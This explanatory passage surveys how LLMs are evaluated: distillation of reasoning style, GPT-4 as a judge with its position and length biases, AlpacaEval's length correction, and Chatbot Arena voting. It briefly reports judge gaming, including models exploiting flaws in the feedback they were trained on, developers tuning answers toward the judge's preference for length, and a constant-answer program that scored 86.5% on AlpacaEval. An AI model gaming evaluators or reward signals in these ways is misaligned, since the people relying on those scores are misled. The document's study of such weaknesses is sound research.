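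### When style is part of the ability

Hu and colleagues found that their model had copied R1's writing style too. It often used words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", which the base model rarely used. When the researchers blocked these words, accuracy fell but stayed comparable, and the model expressed doubt or changed its approach in other ways. The words were mostly a sign that the model had learned to reconsider its work.

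Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, changed the training examples to see which parts mattered. The structure of the reasoning mattered, including reflection on earlier steps and going back to correct them. Training on wrong solutions or removing the typical reasoning words made little difference.

Copying a style can sometimes improve a model's ability, so "style or ability" is a less useful distinction than it seemed in 2023. Checking a calculation and trying another method often leads to a better answer, and a model that copies this pattern can improve even if some of the examples contain mistakes. Copying a format, such as putting an explanation of REINFORCE into a list, doesn't make the explanation more accurate.

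Models can also copy the pattern badly. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes small distilled models that repeated themselves and reconsidered so much that they failed to give any answer. *ReJump* (2025) found that distilled models learned from their teachers to explore alternatives. This helped on a number puzzle that rewards trying many combinations, but could make a model worse than its base model on ordinary mathematics problems.

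A model can lose good habits in the same way. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), the base model backtracked about 12 times per 1,000 tokens. Its training data, 40,000 chemistry solutions written by Kimi K3, contained only 0.23 instances of backtracking per 1,000 tokens, perhaps because Kimi K3 had been given the correct product before it wrote each solution. After training, the model's rate fell to 0.27.

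### Facts remain the weak point

The Berkeley group's conclusion about factual knowledge has held up better. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but 16 points lower on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would score 25%. Science questions require knowledge as well as reasoning, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters can store much less knowledge than a larger one.

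Several studies from 2025 also found that training on reasoning could make models less truthful. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) tested models tuned on R1's reasoning and found many more false answers on three benchmarks. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that distillation alone introduced new, subtler errors on factual questions.

This problem also occurs outside imitation training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) compared R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, with similar models that do not write out long reasoning. Both reasoning models made more false statements than their counterparts on all six tests of long answers, and 38% of QwQ-32B's statements were correct, compared with 51% of its counterpart's. The evidence on R1 is mixed, since DeepSeek reported that it correctly answered 30.1% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA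 benchmark, up from 24.9% for the company's earlier V3 model.

By October 2026, researchers were adjusting the style of training data. *TraceForge* examines whether a student model learns more when the teacher's reasoning is rewritten in the style of the student's model family and the answer stays the same. It cites earlier work in which students sometimes learned more from rewritten reasoning than from the original, but mismatched style and format were associated with weaker coding results.

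## Testing GPT-4 as a judge

In May and June 2023, two groups tested how well GPT-4 worked as a judge. Wang and colleagues at Peking University reused the Vicuna questions and swapped the order of the two answers. The Vicuna team checked its own method in the paper that introduced MT-Bench. The Peking University team found that GPT-4 matched human verdicts 52.7% of the time, while the Vicuna team reported over 80% agreement.

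### Swapping the answers

For each of the 80 questions, the Peking University team sent the judge the original Vicuna prompt twice, once with Vicuna's answer first and once with its opponent's. GPT-4 was the judge in one set of tests and ChatGPT in another.

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's win rate when first | Vicuna's win rate when second | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
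| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 |

GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second. With ChatGPT as the judge, a developer could have reported that Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 66 of the 80 questions, or on only 2, by choosing the order of the answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna's average win rate over the two orders was 37.5%. The Vicuna team's original test had put ChatGPT's answer first, so GPT-4's bias towards the first answer worked against Vicuna.

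### Why close pairs flip

GPT-4's verdicts on Vicuna and ChatGPT changed nine times as often as its verdicts on Vicuna and Alpaca. A simple model used by Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, shows why. Let θ be how much better the judge finds answer A than answer B, and β its preference for whichever answer comes first. Leaving ties aside, the log-odds that it picks A are

2θ + 2β when A comes first, and 2θ − 2β when A comes second.

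Swapping the order of the answers changes the more likely verdict only if β is larger than θ in absolute value. Suppose β is 0.5. If A is slightly better, with θ = 0.2, the judge picks it 80% of the time when it comes first and 35% of the time when it comes second, so the order determines which answer is more likely to win. If A is much better, with θ = 2, the judge picks it 99% of the time when it comes first and 95% when it comes second, so the order hardly matters.

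The Peking University team found that swapping the order of two answers often changed GPT-4's verdict when its scores for them were at most one point apart, but that verdicts were fairly stable when the scores were three or more points apart. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern across pairs of models. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 67.5% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Claude, 73.8% between GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, and 98.8% between GPT-3.5 and untuned LLaMA.

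A changed verdict also suggests that the judge may be guessing. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small open models as judges on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. Their first verdicts were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where they stayed consistent, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where they later changed their verdict.

### Four remedies and their effects

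To measure accuracy, three of the Peking University authors compared Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers to all 80 questions, and the team treated their majority verdict (win, tie or loss) as the correct one. It then added its remedies one at a time.

| Method | GPT-4's accuracy | ChatGPT's accuracy | Cost with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, scores first | 52.7% | 44.4% | $2.00 |
| Reasons before scores | 56.5% | 52.6% | $2.00 |
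| Reasons first, average of three samples | 58.7% | 53.2% | $3.19 |
| Reasons first, average of six samples | 60.9% | 55.6% | $6.38 |
| Three samples in each order | 62.5% | 58.7% | $6.38 |
| The same, with humans for 20% of questions | 73.8% | 71.3% | $23.10 |

Asking for reasons before scores cost nothing extra and helped ChatGPT most. Combined with averaging three samples, it cut the share of ChatGPT's verdicts that changed with the order of the answers from 82.5% to 35.0%. Later work supports this remedy, at least as a way to reduce position bias. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs on which small open judges would normally write something else before their verdict. When the judges were forced to give a verdict immediately, it changed with the order on 89.7% of the pairs, compared with 47.5% when they could write first. Accuracy moved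 by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so a judge can have much less position bias without being noticeably more accurate.

Sampling several judgments averages out randomness but can't remove a bias they all share. For the same $6.38, three samples in each order did 1.6 points better than six in one order, but that is only about one question out of 80, so the study doesn't establish which is better. The first three remedies together raised GPT-4's accuracy by 9.8 points, or about eight questions.

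To decide which questions to send to humans, the team looked at GPT-4's six verdicts on each and calculated their entropy:

−Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the six verdicts with a given outcome, and the sum runs over the three outcomes (win, tie and loss). The entropy is zero if all six verdicts agree and highest if they split evenly. The 16 questions with the highest entropy went to the human judges.

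This last gain is partly built in, because the humans' majority verdict replaced GPT-4's on those 16 questions and was also the answer key. The number of correct verdicts rose by nine. Handing over 16 questions at random would have gained about six, so the entropy did help to find GPT-4's mistakes. The three authors matched the majority verdict 71.7% of the time on average, but this human benchmark is also inflated because each author's own verdict counted towards the majority.

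### The Vicuna team's own tests

Zheng and colleagues wrote the two-turn MT-Bench questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 sometimes confused the two models' earlier answers when it judged the second turn separately, so the team put both complete conversations into one prompt.

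To test for position bias, the team had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict whichever answer came first in 65.0% of cases, compared with 46.2% for GPT-3.5 and 23.8% for Claude-v1. The test was deliberately hard, and even people could not always tell the answers apart. Nearly all the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer. Claude's consistency rose to 56.2% when the team renamed the assistants, so part of its bias was towards the name "Assistant A".

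GPT-3.5 favoured the first answer in this test, though the same product had favoured the second in the Peking University study. The two studies used different prompts and questions, so the direction of position bias evidently depends on more than the model.

The MT-Bench prompt asked for an explanation before the verdict, but GPT-4 sometimes still favored whichever answer came first. When it compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, it picked the first one in both orders, each time explaining that it was more detailed and covered more topics. With three sample judgments in the prompt, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 77.5% of the time, up from 65.0%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

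To test for length bias, the team took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 reword the list items without adding information. The team then put the reworded items in front of the originals, so a five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 preferred it in 2 (8.7%). GPT-4 was clearly better at detecting this kind of repetition, but the test gives little evidence of whether it prefers longer answers that don't repeat themselves, which are much more common.

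GPT-4 judged answers by LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten math questions, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. With the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. Telling it to solve the problem itself before grading cut this to 6. But GPT-4 could still see the models' answers and sometimes copied their mistakes. Asked how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10, it repeated one model's wrong answer of 20, though it correctly answered 19 when given only the question. Having GPT-4 solve each problem separately, then including its solution in the judging prompt as a reference, worked best and left 3 errors. This can only work on problems the judge can solve.

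The team couldn't determine whether model judges favour their own answers. GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when it judged itself than when people judged it, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

### Over 80% agreement and 52.7% accuracy

The two studies differ in which models they compared, how they collected verdicts and what they did with ties.

| | Peking University study | MT-Bench study |
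|---|---|---|
| Models compared | Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT | All pairs of six models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4 |
| Human verdict | Majority of three authors | Individual votes by 58 experts, mostly graduate students |
| GPT-4's verdict | One order, chosen at random | Both orders, with conflicts treated as ties |
| Agreement with ties counted | 52.7% | 66% |
| Agreement without ties | – | 85% |

The 85% agreement rate covers only comparisons in which GPT-4 and the human both picked a winner, which for first-turn answers was 859. It excludes another 484 in which GPT-4 or the human called a tie, or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. Agreement across all 1,343 was 66%, which implies that GPT-4 and the humans agreed on only about a third of the 484. Leaving out ties also raises the agreement expected from random guessing, from 33% with three possible verdicts to 50% with two.

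Most of the remaining gap, between 66% and 52.7%, disappears when the methods are more alike. The Peking University team's figure rose to 62.5% when GPT-4 gave its reasons before its verdict and judged the answers in both orders, and 80 questions are too few to distinguish that from 66%. Agreement also depends on the models being compared. In the MT-Bench study, it ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, excluding ties. A claim of parity is about closely matched models, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

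GPT-4 agreed with humans more often (85%) than two humans agreed with each other (81%), but this doesn't mean it is a better judge than a person. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 85% of the time and individual humans agreed with it 90% of the time, though the humans' own votes counted towards that majority.

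Ties probably also explain a low figure from a much larger study. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench's human votes and warned that "85% agreement" corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. The paper attributes the difference to chance agreement, but correcting 85% for chance gives a kappa of 0.70 when two verdicts are equally common. Its agreement figure leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie, and its kappa apparently includes them. If ties are a third, equally common verdict, a kappa of 0.48 means about 65% agreement, almost exactly what Zheng's team found with ties counted.

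### Judges in 2025 and 2026

Newer models agree with MT-Bench's human voters no more often than GPT-4 did in 2023. In Norman's study, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both agreed with the voters 85% of the time when ties were excluded. The voters often disagree with each other, which probably limits how high agreement can go. Newer models have clearly improved on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o, from 2024, chose the correct answer 67% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it 96% of the time.

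Position bias has shrunk in the best models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that judges such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly ever changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. All eight of the cheaper "typed decision models" in the study did change verdicts. These models return a probability for each option without writing any text, so they cannot give reasons first. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's share of first-answer wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Norman's team had switched off the models' built-in reasoning where they could, which may have made some judges look worse.

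Repeating the same prompt would not have revealed the problem with Qwen 3 8B, which was the most consistent judge tested when the order stayed the same.

Close pairs of answers remain difficult to judge. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compares chatbot answers containing advertisements. When the two answers were swapped, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 changed between about 21% and 32% of their verdicts on average. Most judges in that study leaned towards the version labelled B, but Llama 4 Maverick leaned towards A. The direction can also vary for a single model. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), but leaned towards the second when Zhang and colleagues had it compare summaries.

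Judging both orders therefore remains useful, but treating conflicting verdicts as ties can lower accuracy. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that this rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with MT-Bench's voters from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, a test in which one answer is always clearly better, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%. A tie is never correct there, while judging only one order would sometimes have given the right verdict.

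Evaluators also still send doubtful cases to a better judge, though that judge can now be another model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used JEV, a cheap typed decision model, and passed its uncertain verdicts to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 pairs, this was 0.9 points more accurate than using GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much. JEV's confidence was a good guide to its position bias, since only 3 of the 95 verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped had a confidence of 90% or more.

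Preferences about length now differ between model families. Soumik paired 50 answers with longer versions that added little except filler, and scored each judge by the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The scores were +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With only 50 pairs, Claude's preference for shorter answers could be chance, but Claude clearly didn't favor longer ones as Llama did.

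Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. This is surprising, because even a fair judge should often prefer a longer answer for being more complete. Soumik's pairs are a more direct test of length bias, since the extra length was designed to add little of value.

Formatting had a larger effect. Soumik compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time.

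*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that judges favour answers from their own model family. It tested older open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. For each family, it compared how well the answers did with a judge from that family and with the other three judges. This comparison was needed because Qwen's answers were the strongest, so a Qwen judge could prefer them without being biased. All four families did better with their own family's judge, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to that judge, and this accounted statistically for much of the effect.

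Hiding who wrote each answer does little to stop judges from favouring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges did so even when authorship was hidden, and revealing it slightly reduced the preference. Using judges from several model families helps to balance such preferences, but the results still depend on which families are included. In Awuni's study, changing the families on the panel altered 18.5% of the pairwise results relative to a balanced panel.

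## AlpacaEval: an automatic ranking that rewarded length

In mid-2023, the Stanford group behind Alpaca launched AlpacaEval, a public ranking with GPT-4 as the judge. Developers could run the test for about $11 and submit their own scores. By September, a 13-billion-parameter open model ranked above ChatGPT, probably in part because GPT-4 favored long answers. The group added a correction for length in 2024, but small models soon ranked above much stronger ones again.

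### From a simulator to a ranking

AlpacaEval grew out of AlpacaFarm, which Dubois and colleagues built so that researchers could develop training methods without paying people for every comparison. AlpacaEval's 805 instructions combined the Self-Instruct and Koala questions with 188 from OpenAssistant, 129 from the AI company Anthropic, and the 80 Vicuna questions. A model's score was the share of instructions on which the judge preferred its answer to text-davinci-003's.

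AlpacaFarm imitated a group of crowd workers with 13 simulated judges, made by giving different prompts to GPT-4, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003. Their verdicts matched the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, almost as often as a single rater's did, and cost $12 per 1,000 comparisons instead of $300. AlpacaFarm varied the judges because a single GPT-4 prompt did not reproduce what happened with human raters. When people supplied both the training feedback and the final ratings, models improved for a while and then got worse, because they had begun to exploit flaws in the feedback. When the single prompt did both jobs, the scores kept rising.

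AlpacaEval kept the instructions but went back to a single GPT-4 prompt, which gave more consistent verdicts. The judge ranked the two answers, which appeared in random order. Models could now write up to 2,000 tokens instead of 300, and text-davinci-003 wrote new reference answers without the old length limit. The new answers were probably harder to beat. The group's best 7B model had beaten text-davinci-003 55% of the time in AlpacaFarm but won only 41.2% of the time in AlpacaEval, although the judge had also changed from human raters to GPT-4.

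### How well the judge matched people

The group checked its judge on about 650 pairs of answers, each rated by four crowd workers. AlpacaEval's original project page also gives the result for a rule that always picks the longer answer.

| Judge | Agreement with human majority | Preferred the longer answer | Cost per 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge | 69.2% | 68% | $13.60 |
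| One human rater | 65.7% | 64% | $300 |
| The Vicuna team's GPT-4 judge | 63.2% | 74% | $13.90 |
| Always the longer answer | 62.2% | 100% | $0 |
| ChatGPT | 57.2% | 59% | $0.80 |

Always picking the longer answer matched the crowd workers' preferences almost as often as the Vicuna team's judge did, and only 3.5 percentage points less often than a human rater. Longer answers may often have been better, but the Stanford group also noticed that its crowd workers tended to favour style over factual accuracy. A judge's high agreement with them was therefore weak evidence that it could identify correct answers.

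GPT-4 matched the majority of human raters more often than a single person did, largely because it was more consistent. Its individual verdicts differed from its own most common verdict 14.6% of the time, while a human rater differed from the majority of the others 34.3% of the time. But GPT-4's most common verdict differed from the humans' on 28.4% of the pairs, and collecting more verdicts from GPT-4 would not have reduced that difference.

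*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that AlpacaEval did not correct for length at first because people showed a similar preference for longer answers. That was reasonable for a tool meant to help researchers compare versions of their own models. But a public ranking gave developers a reason to train for the judge's preferences, and they could exploit a fixed judge's preference for length more easily than people's.

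### Scores and answers grow

An early AlpacaEval ranking from 2023 had GPT-4 at 95.3%, Anthropic's Claude at 88.4% and ChatGPT at 86.1%. The best open models were WizardLM-13B (75.3%), Guanaco-65B (71.8%) and Vicuna-13B (70.4%). The ranking used 805 instructions, which kept the standard errors below two points, so ChatGPT's lead over the open models was unlikely to be due to chance. These results were less favorable to open models than most claims of parity at the time.

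The order of the open models was less convincing. Falcon-40B's chat version scored 45.7%, far below models a third of its size. Wang and colleagues found that win rates closely tracked the number of different tokens in an answer. Among their own models, a 13B model tuned on ShareGPT won 70.5% of its comparisons and Tulu 65B won only 61.8%, though Tulu 65B solved more than twice as many GSM8K problems.

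AlpacaFarm had already shown that training on preferences could lengthen answers. Eighty steps of reinforcement learning from human preferences lengthened its 7B model's average answer from 278 characters to 624. A version trained on simulated preferences also wrote longer answers, which left more room for mistakes. Before this training, the model answered "Who made Berlin?" by crediting the German people. Afterwards, it described tribes called Tubal and Jabal arriving around 2300 BC, and a Roman conquest that renamed the city "Berlinium", although the Romans never ruled the area.

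In September 2023, Xwin-LM (2023), a family of chat models built on Llama 2, took first place on AlpacaEval and became the first to pass GPT-4 there. The 70B version won 95.57% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 won 95.28%, a difference well within the margin of error. The 13B version scored 91.8%, above ChatGPT's 89.4%, but it scored only 56.6% on MMLU, where ChatGPT scored 70.0%.

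By October, the developers had reported that new 7B and 13B versions of Xwin-LM beat GPT-4 in 59.8% and 70.4% of direct comparisons, respectively. For the 13B model, which anyone could download, that win rate corresponds to an Elo lead of about 150 points.

The developers also published two sample answers. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, GPT-4 answered "bonsoir" in one sentence. Xwin-LM gave the same word and then explained when to use it, where it comes from and how to pronounce it. Some users would welcome the extra detail and others would find it tiresome, but a judge that favors detail would tend to reward it. In the other sample, about an apple left behind under a plate, Xwin-LM correctly placed the apple in the kitchen and GPT-4 did not, so length does not explain all of Xwin-LM's wins.

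### Version 2

text-davinci-003 had become too weak a reference, with the top models winning over 95% of their comparisons against it. On 3 January 2024, the group released AlpacaEval 2.0, which used GPT-4 Turbo as both the reference and the judge. The new judge gave the probability that a model's answer was better instead of picking a winner, so a probability of 70% earned the model 0.7 of a win. According to AlpacaEval's later project page, this change and a shorter output format unexpectedly reduced the judge's length bias.

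The stronger reference gave models much more room to improve their scores. GPT-4's June 2023 version won only 15.8% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. But length still mattered. GPT-4 Turbo's answers averaged 2,049 characters, while the older model's averaged 1,140. Dubois and colleagues tested the effect of length by comparing GPT-4 Turbo with its own ordinary answers. It won 22.9% of the time when told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

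### How the length correction works

On 12 March 2024, AlpacaEval began ranking models by a length-controlled win rate. This is an estimate of how often the judge would prefer a model's answers if they were as long as the reference answers. It comes from a logistic regression, a statistical model that adds up several influences and converts the total into a probability. With a fixed reference model, the formula is

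P = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψ × γ)

P is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the model's answer, and logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The three terms represent the model, the length difference and the instruction:

- θ measures how well the model does in general against the reference.
- d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the reference answer, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh levels off for large values, so each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict.
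- γ measures how hard an instruction is for the reference model, and ψ measures how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

The calculation first estimates γ for each of the 805 instructions, using the results of more than 120 models. It then fits θ, φ and ψ separately for each model, so adding a new model does not change the other models' scores. Finally, it sets d to zero, which removes the length term, and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

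Suppose that for one instruction the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4 and the length term is 0.8. The total is 0.4, which gives the model a 60% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the chance falls to 40%.

A developer could try to exploit the correction by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributed the losses to length. When the group did this to GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%. The group then added a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a larger value. This lowered the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected score.

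### Before and after

The table shows the models' win rates in percent when Dubois and colleagues gave them no instruction about length, asked for concise answers, or asked for detailed ones.

| Model | Raw: standard | Raw: concise | Raw: detailed | Corrected: standard | Corrected: concise | Corrected: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 | 22.9 | 64.3 | 50.0 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
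| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8 | 9.4 | 23.2 | 30.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 25.3 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3 | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.7 | 23.0 | 23.2 |

The correction removed most of the advantage that GPT-4 Turbo gained from writing more, and nearly all of Mixtral's. Claude 2.1 still scored five points above its standard score when it gave more detail. Some of the remaining effect may be fair, since a very short answer can leave out something useful.

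The ranking changed a good deal. These are some of the results from 19 March 2024, with lengths in characters.

| Model | Average length | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | 7th to 2nd |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | 29th to 9th |
| Snorkel's tuned Mistral, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | 2nd to 10th |
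| Contextual AI's tuned Mistral | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | 3rd to 11th |

Before the correction, both tuned Mistral models, each with 7 billion parameters, ranked above Claude 3 Opus. Open models trained on preferences lost the most from the correction. The group thought this was consistent with such models having exploited the judge's length bias, but did not show that anyone had done so deliberately.

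The group also compared AlpacaEval's ranking with the one from Chatbot Arena's public votes. Correcting for length raised the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Arena's voters may like long answers too, and Arena later introduced a correction for style. If removing the length effect brought the ranking produced by the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, closer to the voters' ranking, the judge's bias was probably stronger than theirs.

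### What the correction could not fix

The correction works poorly for a model whose answers are almost always longer than the reference, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. With few short answers to learn from, the regression can't easily separate the effect of the model's quality from the effect of length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raised this problem after an experiment in which training lengthened a model's answers by 1,883 characters on average.

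It is also unclear what the correction should remove. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) attributed much of the preference for longer answers to the extra information they contain, and a judge is right to count that information if it is useful. The corrected score estimates only how two models would compare if their answers were equally long.

Scores kept climbing after the correction. In July 2024, GPT-4o led with a corrected win rate of 57.5%, according to a snapshot in *What is AlpacaEval?*, a reference page by the software company Klu. By 27 December, a tuned version of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had reached 76.7%, a score its developers had submitted themselves. The correction for length had lowered its win rate by only about a point, from 77.8%. It seems more likely that the small model had learned to produce other features that GPT-4 Turbo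 rated highly than that it was much better than GPT-4o at these fairly simple instructions.

In October 2024, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* reported that a program that gave the same answer to every instruction achieved a corrected win rate of 86.5%, higher than any real model on the December list. A top rank from a model judge therefore isn't enough to show that a model can answer the questions at all, so someone still has to read the answers or test the model another way.

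### Use in 2026

Hardly anyone still relies on AlpacaEval to rank the leading models. Klu described it as stale in October 2026 because the official ranking had not changed since 27 December 2024. The maintainers added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, but the scores it gives are not comparable with the published ones. In May 2026, the tracking site LLM Stats listed only four models on its *AlpacaEval 2.0* page, led by IBM's Granite 3.3 8B.

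Researchers still use the test to compare training methods. In June 2026, the benchmark tracker Wizwand listed AlpacaEval 2.0 results that it had added within the previous few weeks. Comparing training methods is closer to the test's original purpose, since a researcher can start several runs from the same base model and keep the judge fixed. Answer length still complicates these comparisons. In *ConfPO* (2025), a standard method of training on preferences raised a Mistral model's corrected win rate from 4.8% to 18.1%, while the model's average answer grew from 953 characters to 1,732.

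## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by public vote

On 24 April 2023, less than a month after releasing Vicuna, LMSYS began collecting votes on a public website called Chatbot Arena. Visitors asked their own questions and judged the answers themselves, so developers could not train on a fixed list of questions or tailor answers to a model judge. The site became the best-known ranking of chatbots. A high rank soon became very valuable to companies, and they began to tune their models for the voters.

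### How the site works

A visitor types any request, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then votes for one of them, for "tie" or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and votes cast once the names are shown don't count. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena: An Open Platform for Evaluating LLMs by Human Preference* that the team also filters out conversations that mention names such as GPT or Anthropic, since a model may reveal its identity in an answer.

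By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. About 77% of the conversations were in English. The site matched models of similar strength more often, because it takes more votes to tell which of them is better. Each model had about 8,000 votes on average, enough to measure a win rate near 50% to within about one percentage point, compared with 11 points for the 80 Vicuna questions.

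### From first place to fourth in a week

Zheng and colleagues published the first ranking on 3 May 2023, with nine open models and 4,700 votes. Vicuna came first with an Elo rating of 1169. It was LMSYS's own model, though the hidden names left little room for favouritism. A week later the group added GPT-4, Claude, GPT-3.5 and the open model RWKV, and Vicuna fell to fourth, with 1083. The ratings below come from the first ranking and from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023), which covers 13,000 votes, including the first week's.

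| Model | First ranking | Second ranking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | 1274 | – |
| Claude-v1 | – | 1224 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 1155 | – |
| Vicuna-13B | 1169 | 1083 | −86 |
| Koala-13B | 1082 | 1022 | −60 |
| RWKV-4-Raven-14B | – | 989 | – |
| OpenAssistant (Pythia 12B) | 1065 | 928 | −137 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 985 | 918 | −67 |
| StableLM-7B | 858 | 906 | +48 |
| Alpaca-13B | 1008 | 904 | −104 |
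| FastChat-T5-3B | 951 | 902 | −49 |
| Dolly 2.0 | 944 | 863 | −81 |
| LLaMA-13B | 932 | 826 | −106 |

Vicuna was 72 points behind GPT-3.5, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Under the Elo formula, this gap gives Vicuna an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(72/400)), or 40%, with ties counted as half a win. Later rankings gave similar expected scores of 37% after 27,000 votes (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)*, 2023) and 40% after 42,000.

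Vicuna did much worse against GPT-4, which won 82% of their matches that did not end in a tie. The ratings predict only 75%, but that prediction includes ties, and the two figures would agree if about a fifth of the matches were ties.

An expected score of 40% is compatible with the claim that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The 90% compares total marks, while the expected score is based on votes, and a visitor who slightly prefers ChatGPT's answer casts the same vote as one who finds Vicuna's useless. LMSYS also noticed that many visitors asked easy questions, on which Vicuna could do as well as GPT-4, and this probably helped Vicuna win as often as it did.

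The votes are consistent with the less publicised result of the Vicuna test, in which GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions. That figure counts every tie as a win for Vicuna, so it should be somewhat higher than 40%. But the votes contradict the impression many readers took from the headline, that people would hardly notice which of the two they were using.

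Vicuna's rating fell by 86 points between the first and second rankings, although the model had not changed. Under Elo, the winner of a match gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average rating stays the same. It was 1000 in each of the first three rankings. The four models added in the second ranking averaged 1160, which left the nine original models with an average of about 928, 71 points lower than before. Vicuna therefore fell only 15 points relative to the average of the original models.

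LMSYS gave the same basic explanation, that the open models were now losing many matches to stronger opponents. It also wrote that the ratings of all the open models had fallen, but StableLM's had risen by 48 points. The first ranking was probably uneven, because the team at first paired models by its own guess about their strength and later switched to random pairs.

### What visitors reward

Google's PaLM 2, which powered Bard, joined later in May and was rated 12 points below Vicuna, even though it won 53% of its matches against Vicuna. It did comparatively well against the four leading models but lost unusually often to weak ones. It lost to models outside the top four in 21.6% of all its matches, compared with 12.8% for GPT-3.5. A single rating cannot represent this pattern, because it implies that a model that does well against strong opponents will do even better against weak ones.

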